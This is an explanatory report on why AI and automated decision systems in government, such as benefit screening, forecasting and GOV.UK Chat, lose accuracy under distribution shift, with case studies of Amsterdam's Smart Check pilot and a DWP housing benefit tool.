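# How AI systems used in public administration fail under new conditions

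## What public bodies use AI for and what reliability means there

Public administration is the everyday work of government, such as assessing claims, collecting taxes, issuing documents, warning people about floods and explaining the rules. Agencies have tried for decades to automate parts of it, at first with rules that experts wrote by hand and more recently with machine learning, in which a statistical procedure extracts a pattern from past cases and applies it to new ones. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is built this way. The method works as long as new cases resemble the old ones. In government that often changes, for example when a parliament changes the rules for a benefit or a pandemic puts a different group of people out of work.

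### Four kinds of system

A predictive model scores a person or a claim. In Santa Clara County, California, the Silicon Valley Triage Tool uses records from seven county agencies to estimate which homeless people will cost public services the most over the next year, so that the county can offer those people permanent housing first. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) point out in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* that choosing to predict cost was itself a policy decision. Even if the tool predicts cost accurately, it could be a poor guide to need, because a young person who costs little now but will suffer and cost more over the long term would rank low.

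Forecasting models predict an event or a quantity for a place and a time, such as a river's height on Thursday or next month's number of benefit claims. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European states fund jointly, has run a machine-learned weather model in daily operation since February 2025, alongside an older model based on the equations of physics. Weather forecasters can check their predictions within days, but Santa Clara County has to wait a year to check its predictions of what homeless people will cost. If it houses someone during that year, it can't find out what that person would have cost on the street.

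Language-model assistants are chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on a large language model, a general-purpose system trained on enormous amounts of text. Some applications also connect the model to trusted outside documents, which *The NAO's AI Strategy* (National Audit Office, 2026) calls retrieval-augmented generation. Britain's GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers questions about tax or childcare using about 80,000 web pages of government guidance. Between its quiet release in March 2026 and its official launch in May, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

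An agent goes further and carries out a task in several steps, using other software. Ukraine has put one, Diia.AI, into its national services app. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) describes a resident writing that she needs a residency certificate and receiving it within minutes. The agent was still in open beta testing when it launched in the app in May 2026. Britain is moving in the same direction, and the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* page lists plans for a version of GOV.UK Chat in March 2027 that works through a question in repeated steps. An error is more serious when a system acts than when it answers a question, because a wrong certificate is already an official document, while someone who gets a wrong answer may still check it against the guidance.

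Much of what officials and newspapers call AI involves no learning at all. Data matching compares records from two sources by fixed rules and picks out discrepancies. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which sent welfare recipients demands for money they often did not owe, worked this way. Other systems execute a formula. When Stanford Medical Center's allocation of Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff, its personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm", but the algorithm had applied exactly the rules that decision-makers chose. Levy and colleagues recount how similar confusion held up a New York City task force on automated decisions, which spent its first months unable to agree on what it was studying, or even whether an Excel spreadsheet counted. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the definition in the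 EU's AI Act leaves out systems that run only on rules people have written.

Fixed rules and learned patterns can both go out of date, but an official can spot an outdated rule by reading it, while a learned pattern isn't written as text that anyone can check. So evidence from data matching and fixed-rule automation applies to AI only where the failure works the same way, as when an agency sends out thousands of wrong decisions before anyone examines one.

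### How far governments have adopted AI

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed used AI in at least one area of government. In public services the figure was 27 of 36, up from 22 of 33 in the previous survey. The data cover 2023 and 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States, which did not take part. They also give little idea of scale, since a country can be counted for having one chatbot in one ministry. Safeguards are much less common than use. Of the 36 countries, 14 require a risk assessment before deployment and 11 carry out audits afterwards.

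The United States publishes an inventory of individual uses, which gives a better idea of scale. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 figure of about 2,130. Neither percentage deserves much weight, partly because NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mostly by reporting research projects it had previously left out. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the national rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

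Among uses for which agencies reported a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks.

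Smaller governments are also moving from planning AI to using it. The 2026 survey by Digital.govt.nz, the New Zealand government's site on digital policy, counted 167 AI uses in operation, about three times as many as a year earlier. Few of the uses in operation a year earlier dealt directly with the public.

### Training, testing and deployment

*Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, uses the example of a public employment service that wants to know which jobseekers need a place on a training course. Such a service might have records of 100,000 past jobseekers, showing their age, schooling, work history and whether they were still unemployed a year later.

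Developers set 20,000 of those records aside. In training, an algorithm uses the other 80,000 to adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the known outcomes as well as they can. In testing, the developers run the trained model on the 20,000 records it has never processed and compare its predictions with what happened. If the results are good enough, the service moves to deployment, and caseworkers start using the scores for people who come in now, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

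The test result therefore describes people from the same files as the training data. It applies to today's jobseekers only if they are similar to the people in those files. If a large factory closes, hundreds of workers in their fifties with long, steady careers might register in one week. In the old records, such people found work quickly because few of them lost their jobs at the same time in the same town. The model rates the new jobseekers as low risk, so many of them miss the course they need.

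A difference of this sort between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Statisticians distinguish several types, depending on whether the change is in the mix of cases or in the link between a case and its outcome. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues explain that, because of such shifts, tests can make a model look considerably better than it is. They add that public institutions, often short of technical staff, find it hard to monitor their models for shifts they did not expect.

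With language models, the agency usually does only the last part of this work. Google trained Gemini, the model Diia.AI runs on, and the agency can test only how the assistant handles a sample of questions. Britain used a large sample. More than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The service reported the same level of performance in the weeks after release. That is encouraging for questions like those in the pilots, but it does not show how the assistant will handle questions about a benefit introduced later.

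### Correct, and there when needed

Reliability in a public service means that the output is correct and that the service is available when someone needs it. Either can fail without the other. For example, a chatbot can run without interruption while quoting last year's benefit rates, and a well-tested claims model is unusable when its data centre loses power.

An assistant or an agent is correct in roughly the same sense as a clerk, for example when its answer matches the rules in force or the certificate has the right address. A single prediction is harder to judge. If a model gives a jobseeker a 30% chance of long-term unemployment and she finds work within a month, that does not make the model wrong. One has to check whether about three in ten of all the people who scored 30% became long-term unemployed. Statisticians call this agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies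 calibration.

Availability is the share of time in which people can use the service. Availability of 99.5% allows about 44 hours of outage a year, which do more damage in the week of a tax deadline than spread over winter nights. Everyone notices an outage, but wrong outputs can continue for months before anyone notices them. An agency can accept lower availability to reduce wrong outputs, by switching off a model it distrusts or having it pass doubtful cases to staff, provided it still has the staff to do the work.

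Companies face both problems but can avoid them more easily. An insurer whose model does badly on very young drivers can stop selling to them. A benefits agency has to deal with every claim, including those from groups that barely appear in its records. Data on such groups are often the most expensive to collect, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note, so the model tends to have learned least about them.

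When legislation changes an eligibility rule from a set date, every past decision in the training data reflects the old rule, and there are no decisions under the new one to learn from. Many anxious people may also visit the website around that date, so the system may become less accurate and less available at the same time.

People also cannot turn to another provider, as someone with accounts at two banks can when one is offline, because only one office pays unemployment benefit. Levy and colleagues observe that people with the least money deal with government agencies most, partly because they have fewer private options, and that they are often not told about an algorithm or given a way to opt out of it. The agencies may also have little choice of supplier. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the British House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described a public sector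 dependent on a few large technology companies.

People in this position also find it hard to contest a mistake. Robodebt, which went on for nearly four years, required the people it accused to show that they had not been overpaid, as did a Michigan system that accused unemployment claimants of fraud. This is unjust, and it also leaves the agency knowing less about its own system's mistakes. An error that nobody manages to contest stays on file as a correct decision, and developers may later train or test a model on it. Only 8 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey had feedback or complaint mechanisms for citizens to report problems with government AI.

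### Systems that governments gave up

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab with the foundation Carnegie UK, identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Of these, 32 were in policing and law and 12 were for detecting welfare fraud. The researchers asked experts in each country for examples and searched press reports and official documents by keyword. They finished in September 2020, so the count predates today's chatbots.

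The researchers recorded, on average, more than two reasons for cancelling each system. The most common was doubt within government about whether the system was effective, which contributed in 31 cases. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed in 26, press investigations in 24, legal action in 19, and officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias in 13. Half of the systems were already in use when the authorities stopped them, and most of those cancellations followed critical press coverage, a government review or a court challenge.

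The count of 61 is not a failure rate, because few of the governments published a register of their systems and nobody knows how many they were running. The search was also more likely to find failures that had reached a newspaper or a court than those an agency had concealed. Some entries are not failures at all. Eighteen were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition that the local police may never have used. Another was a trial that served its purpose, in which the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outsiders to evaluate a crime-prediction program called PRECOBS and then dropped it.

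The largest category, "effectiveness", is also the least informative for the study of changed conditions. It covers both systems that never worked and any that worked until something around them changed. Distinguishing the two requires measurements of the same system before and after the change.

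## How changed data make predictions wrong

Statisticians describe distribution shifts using X for a case's features, such as a jobseeker's age and last job, and Y for its outcome, such as whether she was still out of work a year later. The joint distribution, P(X,Y), gives the share of all cases that have each combination of features and outcome. An agency's options for dealing with a shift depend on which part of P(X,Y) has changed.

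### The types of shift

Suppose 10% of an employment service's clients are over 50, and 40% of those stay out of work for a year. Then 4% of all clients are both over 50 and long-term unemployed. One can also start from the outcome: if 20% of all clients become long-term unemployed, and 20% of that group is over 50, the product is again 4%. In general,

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

The vertical bar means "given". P(Y|X) is how often an outcome occurs among people with certain features, and P(X|Y) is how common those features are among people with that outcome.

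In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), does not. For example, the over-50s might grow from 10% to 30% of clients while each of them still has a 40% risk. The service then makes more of its predictions about a group for which the model had few training examples.

In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of features given the outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. During an epidemic, the share of callers to a health advice line who have flu might rise from 5% to 20%, while people with flu report the same symptoms as before. Label shift is most plausible where the outcome causes the features, as an illness causes symptoms.

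Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given the inputs X. When a parliament lowers the income limit for a housing benefit, a couple earning 2,500 euros a month may lose their entitlement, so a claim that would have been correct last year would now be incorrect.

The definitions overlap because label shift also changes P(Y|X). In an epidemic, for example, a fever is more likely to mean flu. But that change depends on a single number, the new share of callers with flu, whereas a new law can change the outcome differently for every kind of household.

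Shifts of only one kind are rare. The factory closure in the earlier example changes both the mix of jobseekers and their chances of finding work. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) say in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of all three kinds.

### Reweighting old data, and where it stops working

Training selects the model with the lowest average error on the old records, but the agency wants the lowest average error on the new cases. It can get from one to the other by giving each old record the weight

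w = P_new(X,Y) / P_old(X,Y)

Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same in the old and new data, so it cancels from the ratio P_new(X, Y) / P_old(X, Y) and leaves P_new(X) / P_old(X). In the employment service, the share of clients over 50 rose from 10% to 30%, so each client over 50 in the old files gets a weight of 30/10, or 3, and each younger one gets 70/90, or about 0.78. Developers then retrain the model on the weighted records. They need the new clients' ages but not their outcomes, so they can retrain in the week the mix changes. With dozens of features, there are too many combinations to count, so developers usually train a second model to tell old records from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights.

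Under label shift the weight is P_new(Y) / P_old(Y), which is 4 for callers in the old data who had flu and about 0.84 for the rest. The advice line doesn't know what share of today's callers have flu, but it can work this out from how many the model flags. Suppose that in testing the model flagged 80% of callers with flu and 10% of the others, and that it now flags 24% of all callers. If p is the share with flu, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24, so p is 20%. This answer is right only if flu has the same symptoms as before, because a new strain with different symptoms would change the 80%.

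Reweighting can only use people who are in the files. If 80 of 80,000 old records belong to people over 60, and that group becomes 10% of clients, each of the 80 gets a weight of 100, and a few unusual careers among them can distort the predictions for everyone of that age. If the files contain nobody over 60, the model has to extrapolate, which some models do better than others. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut whole regions out of 40 datasets, trained models on what remained and tested them on the missing part. A model that adds up smooth curves, one for each feature or pair of features, lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method that combines many small decision trees. All 40 tasks involved predicting a number. The link between features and outcome stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test concept shift.

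Under concept shift, the weight contains P_new(Y|X), which can be estimated only from new outcomes. For example, two towns could have identical old records and the same mix of new jobseekers, but the over-50s still have a 40% risk of long-term unemployment in one town and, after a factory closure, a 70% risk in the other. If the employment service has only the old records and the new clients' features, any method it uses must give the same prediction in both towns because the data are the same, and that prediction will be wrong in at least one of them.

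Outcomes determined by law are a partial exception. If the old files record income, staff can recompute which past claims would have been correct under the new limit and train the system on the results. This method doesn't work for outcomes the law doesn't determine, such as whether a person would have found a job.

### Fifteen tasks with a measured gap

TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner and colleagues published in 2023, contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks built from American public data. For each task, the researchers trained models on some groups of people or institutions and held back another group. They then compared the models' accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on unseen records from the training groups and on the held-back group. The accuracy gaps below are for the better of two tuned tree-based models, XGBoost and LightGBM.

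| What the model predicts | What differs between training and test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.49 |
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Outside estimate of credit risk | −22.58 |
| Public health insurance, low-income people | Disability | −14.46 |
| Low degree-completion rate at a college | Type of institution | −11.16 |
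| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.30 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.05 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | −5.94 |
| High blood lead in a child | Poverty | −5.12 |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.48 |
| High blood pressure | Body-mass index | −4.36 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | −3.39 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | −2.58 |
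| Receipt of food stamps | Region | −2.39 |
| Unemployment | Education | −1.28 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Region | −1.25 |

The food-stamps task resembles work a benefits agency might do. It covers low-income adults with a child in the household, and the held-back region is a group of southern states. States run the programme under their own rules, so a concept shift is likely, yet the loss was only 2.4 points. In the health-insurance task, the loss was six times as large when the data shifted from people without disabilities to people with them. Disability is a route to public insurance in the United States, so the same age and income predict coverage differently for people with disabilities.

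The researchers kept only tasks where good models showed a statistically significant gap, so the table shows how large a loss can be, but not how often a change of region or group causes one.

Across all tasks and 19 types of model, accuracy inside and outside the training groups had a correlation of 0.81, partly because an easy task stays easy in a new region. The gap between the two accuracies tended to be larger where the share of positive outcomes, P(Y), had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues call this label shift, but they use the term loosely for any change in P(Y), including one caused by a change in the rules. Methods designed to withstand shifts helped little, and where they narrowed the gap, they did so mainly by making the model less accurate on the groups it was trained on.

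A model may make more errors on a new group simply because that group is harder to predict, so a gap in accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong pattern. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing a model trained on another group with one trained on the new group's own data. When they moved models between the largest and smallest demographic groups in five popular datasets, the moved models made few extra errors. Moving models between places added more errors.

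### Why missing variables make concept shift common

Liu and colleagues split each loss of accuracy between two places into a part caused by a different mix of people and a part caused by a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given a person's features. To measure the second part, they compared the model's errors in each place on kinds of people common in both. Since the features match, any difference has to come from P(Y|X). Such a change is called a Y|X-shift, and it accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of the 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than eight points.

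Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, extended the analysis to nearly every pairing the US census data allowed. They trained models on data from one of 51 state-level areas and tested them on another, for three prediction tasks: whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult has moved house in the past year, and whether a low-income person has public health insurance. This gave 2,550 ordered pairs per task and 7,650 in total. The losses again came mainly from Y|X-shifts.

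Both groups of researchers blame missing variables. Here is how that works, with invented numbers. Suppose that a manager with a degree has an 80% chance of a high income if she speaks fluent English and a 30% chance if she does not, and that this is true everywhere. In California 90% of such managers are fluent, so 75% of them have high incomes. In Puerto Rico 20% are fluent, and the figure is 40%. If the data include language, nothing about the pattern has changed. If they don't, the same degree and the same job mean 75% in one place and 40% in the other. Writing U for the missing variable,

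P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,U) × P(U|X), summed over the values of U

so P(Y|X) can change even when P(Y|X,U) is fixed.

Liu and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict high incomes, and its accuracy fell by 10.3 points when they tested it in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell most for graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The researchers suspected that language was the reason, so they added English proficiency from the census survey to the data, and the loss shrank to 2.1 points. Adding the same variable made no significant difference when they moved the model from California to South Dakota, so a variable that improves predictions in one place may not improve them in another.

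Administrative records are especially prone to this problem because an agency collects only what it needs to decide a claim. Much of what determines a person's later outcome is irrelevant to the claim or too private to ask about. A jobseeker's file may include her age and past wages but not that her mother is ill or that her bus route has closed. The census income task had only nine features, so predictions based on them rely on everything else staying the same.

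A missing variable can also influence the features. A state's economic policy, for example, affects both household incomes and who receives food stamps. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show that when such a variable changes, P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) can all change together, so correcting for one at a time is ineffective. They recommend collecting more variables, including ones that give only limited information about the missing variable. In their tests on TableShift data, an XGBoost model restricted to features that clearly cause the outcome averaged 69.9% accuracy on the held-back groups, compared with 77.0% when it used every available feature.

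Not every loss of performance comes mainly from a Y|X-shift. In one example, Liu and colleagues applied a 2010 model of public insurance coverage in New York to data from 2017. It lost 6.4 points, and only 13% of that loss came from a Y|X-shift. Unrecorded circumstances may vary less over time within one state than they do between states. The passage of time can also affect fairness. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) tested income models trained on individual states' 2014 data on people surveyed in 2018. The models could become less accurate and also widen the gap between demographic groups in how often they predicted a high income.

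Zeng and colleagues found that a few dozen new outcomes can improve predictions under concept shift. They turned each census record into sentences, used a language model to convert the sentences into numbers, and trained a small neural network on the result. Adjusting that network with 32 people from the new state, whose outcomes were known, improved the health-insurance predictions by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift. These are points of macro F1, which counts performance on the rarer outcome as heavily as on the common one. For income, the adjustment was only marginally better than other uses of the same data. The researchers also used another 32 people with known outcomes to choose the model's settings, so the method needed 64 in total.

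Sixty-four cases is a small number for a benefits agency, whose staff could investigate that many claims in a week. An employment service that predicts year-long unemployment has to wait a year to learn even one outcome.

### Whether more capable models remove the problem

Most of the models in these studies belong to an older generation than tabular foundation models, which learn general patterns from huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. An agency gives such a model its past records with their outcomes, and the model predicts new cases by comparing them with these records, without further training. Tabular foundation models often beat XGBoost and LightGBM on ordinary tests.

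In July 2026, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift datasets, which cover credit repayment, voting and blood lead in children (*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*). Two of the models needed too much computing power for the voting data. They report that all nine did worse on the held-back groups, with gaps from 0.003 to 0.060, although their breakdown by type of training data includes a few slight improvements. The gaps were largest on the lead data and smallest on the voting data.

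These figures are ROC-AUC scores, not percentages of correct predictions. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. A gap of 0.060 means that the model ranks a child without raised lead above a child with raised lead in six more of every hundred such pairs. A gap of 0.003 is negligible. For the credit data, the comparison inside the training distribution used only 278 people, so chance alone could move the result by about 0.03.

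Whether a gap of 0.06 in ROC-AUC matters to a benefits agency depends on how it uses the scores. If it offers 2,000 training places to the 2,000 people ranked highest, a somewhat worse ranking sends some places to people who need them less. That harm is real but limited, although ROC-AUC describes the whole ranking and the agency uses only the top of it. The risk is greater for an agency that acts on everyone above a fixed probability, because ROC-AUC ignores calibration and would stay the same if every predicted probability doubled. It is also unaffected by pure label shift, in which the share of positive cases changes but positive and negative cases each look as they did before. On the same credit data, where the main change is in the share of people who repay, the best tree-based model in TableShift lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The small gaps in the 2026 evaluation are therefore weak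 reassurance.

The evaluation supports buying a better model, because models that ranked people well inside the training distribution generally ranked them well outside it. Gardner and colleagues found the same for older methods. An agency that upgrades can expect better predictions for unfamiliar cases too. Models pretrained on real tables performed best on the held-back groups because they were better everywhere, but the gap between their performance inside and outside the training distribution was no smaller than other models'.

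The type of shift also affects how well a model's accuracy on the original data predicts its accuracy on new data. Liu and colleagues compared the two for 22 algorithms with many settings each. When they created a covariate shift by changing the mix of ages, accuracy on the original data accounted for 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. Between California and Puerto Rico, where the Y|X-shift was strong, it accounted for 19%. So under a strong Y|X-shift, the model that scores best in an agency's own tests may not be the best one for the new conditions. A later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), found that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

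The largest comparison is *Beyond IID* (2026), which covers 142 datasets and comes partly from Prior Labs, the company behind the leading tabular foundation model, TabPFN. Foundation models performed best when the test cases were a random sample of the same data. They stayed competitive when the test cases came from a later period, if the training data had no more than 100,000 rows. Older methods performed best on larger datasets and on groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. A national benefits agency extending a model to new offices could easily face both conditions.

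Average accuracy can also hide a strong model's failure on one group. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated a population of four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data. On a test with equal numbers from each group, TabPFN-3 averaged about 66% accuracy, but only about 31% for the worst-served group. The model predicts by weighting the past records that seem most relevant, and for a typical member of a small group, only 23% of that weight went to records from the same group. Retraining 0.016% of the model's parameters raised that share to 56% and improved accuracy for the worst-served group. This fits the theory, because only the groups' sizes had changed and the old data still contained the right answers.

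General language models bring knowledge that is in neither town's records, so they may partly escape the two-towns argument. Zeng and colleagues added outside knowledge in the form of Wikipedia text about each state's economy. After adjustment with 32 local outcomes, the added text raised the health-insurance score by 1.4 points on average but made the predictions about moving house worse. Today's language models are much stronger than the ones in that study and may make better use of such text. A model that reads a new benefit law can work out who is now entitled, which the old files could not show, but it cannot learn from the law how many of those people will claim or how long a jobseeker will be out of work.

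## Why results from a pilot may not hold in full use

An agency that worries about distribution shift can try its system on a limited number of current cases before relying on it. Because such a pilot involves current applicants and rules, it should expose problems that a test on old records would miss. It can still overstate how well the system will work, because full use may involve different applicants, staff or procedures.

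Amsterdam built a welfare model that did well in internal tests but had problems in a live pilot. Two British departments ran successful pilots, but after they expanded them, a much smaller share of their checks found a wrong claim. Only the Amsterdam system learned from data, but officials use pilots of both kinds of system to predict how the full system will perform.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

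When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes doubtful applications to an investigator, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in more of them, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

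*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, the city's welfare fraud model, which the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained through a records request. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the features so that staff can see what produced a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background. Any application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

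The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than 50% of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The gap exists because investigators deal only with people who are already under suspicion. The model learned which suspicious applications deserved a closer look, but it then had to score everyone, including the large majority whom no caseworker would have suspected. The city also admitted that its labels depended partly on the judgement of whoever assigned them.

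Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked experts to re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The caseworkers more often made mistakes about Dutch nationals and women.

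The developers responded by reweighting the training data to make the model fairer. They gave more weight to past applicants who were Western nationals and had merited investigation, or were non-Western nationals and had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and being labeled as meriting investigation, so features correlated with nationality became less useful for predicting that label. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at about the same rate. The gap between parents and other applicants widened, but the city had not checked for that.

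In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model could pick out applications worth investigating better than staff could, and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In the live pilot, during the spring and summer of 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it led mostly to more investigations, and that the applications it flagged deserved investigation about as often as those flagged by caseworkers. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project.

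The city's own account is more favorable to the model. According to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because it is unclear what anyone compared the model with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, any comparison has to use different applicants from an earlier period. Both accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, and that was the alderman's reason for stopping.

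### What a lower base rate does to precision

To see how much the difference between 50% and 7% can matter, suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that merit investigation (its true-positive rate) and 30% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). These rates are assumptions, not measurements of Smart Check.

If 500 of 1,000 applications merit investigation, the model flags 350 of them correctly and another 150 wrongly. Precision is 350/500, or 70%. If only 70 of 1,000 merit investigation, it flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly, and precision falls to 49/328, or about 15%. The model treats each kind of application exactly as before, but there are now far more blameless people for it to be wrong about. Writing b for the base rate,

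precision = 0.7b / (0.7b + 0.3(1 − b))

The scores themselves also stop meaning what they meant in training. Statisticians correct them using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If a score of 0.56 is calibrated on the training data, its odds are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The prior odds, which apply before anyone looks at an application's features, are 50/50, or 1, in the training data and 7/93, or 0.075, among ordinary applicants. If this is a pure label shift, so that each kind of application looks the same as before,

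new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds) = 1.27 × 0.075 / 1 = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of 0.096/1.096, or about 9%. Only about one in eleven people who score 0.56 merit investigation, so a city that investigates everyone above that score may wrongly think each of them is more likely than not to merit it. The score would have to be about 0.94 for the real probability to be 56%.

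The 7% in this calculation is the share of people that caseworkers flagged. The true base rate is unknown, because caseworkers flag some people unnecessarily and miss others. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but an application can contain a serious mistake without being fraudulent. The table gives the results for several possible base rates.

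| Base rate | Share of all applications flagged | Precision | Corrected value of a 0.56 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 56% |
| 20% | 38% | 37% | 24% |
| 7% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| 3% | 31% | 7% | 4% |

Smart Check's real error rates may have been worse than the assumed ones. Calculations from figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the model's first version show that it caught about 44% of the Dutch applicants who merited investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of those who did not. For non-Dutch applicants, the rates were 59% and 44%. At a base rate of 7%, these rates would give a precision of about 11% for Dutch applicants and 9% for non-Dutch applicants.

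However, pure label shift is a doubtful assumption here and probably makes the result too pessimistic. Someone had already found the innocent people in the training files suspicious. Ordinary innocent applicants look less suspicious, so the model should wrongly flag a smaller share of them. The calculation shows how large the effect can be but doesn't reconstruct what happened in the pilot.

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would certainly have reduced the number of investigations, but neither it nor the odds correction would change the order in which the model ranks applicants. The model is useful only if the applicants it ranks highest warrant investigation more often than the same number chosen by caseworkers, and the pilot did not establish that. It is also unclear why the earlier trial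 on applications from 2021 and 2022 did not reveal the threshold problem.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, because the change in base rate should, if anything, have led the model to wrongly flag a larger share of non-Dutch applicants. In the figures for the first model, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group in data like these. It would then have flagged 28% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of the blameless non-Dutch ones. If nearly everyone in both groups is blameless, those same error rates mean that a larger share of non-Dutch applicants is wrongly flagged, but the city found the opposite.

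The reweighting may have overcorrected if the applicants of 2023 differed from those the developers had tested it on. That might explain the result on nationality, but the developers had not tried to correct for gender. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and a gap of 2.2 points between two groups of 800 could easily arise by chance. The pattern in the pilot also resembles the one in the caseworkers' own mistakes, which may help explain the results or may be a coincidence.

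### The housing benefit model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an automated tool to select housing benefit claims for review. The tool weighs characteristics such as the claimant's age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy. It does not use machine learning, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). In the department's pilot, 64% of the claims the tool marked as high-risk involved the wrong amount of benefit. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, reports in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that the department cited this result to justify profiling all housing benefit claimants.

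In full use, reviewers found errors in 37% of the flagged claims in 2020-21, 34% in 2021-22 and 37% in 2022-23. Based on the pilot, the department could expect 56 unnecessary reviews for every 100 wrong claims it found. In full use it carried out about 178, assuming an error rate of 36%, roughly the average of the three years. More than 200,000 people with correct claims went through a review. This cost the government about £4.4 million, or about £22 per person, not counting the time claimants spent finding documents or the worry of being under suspicion.

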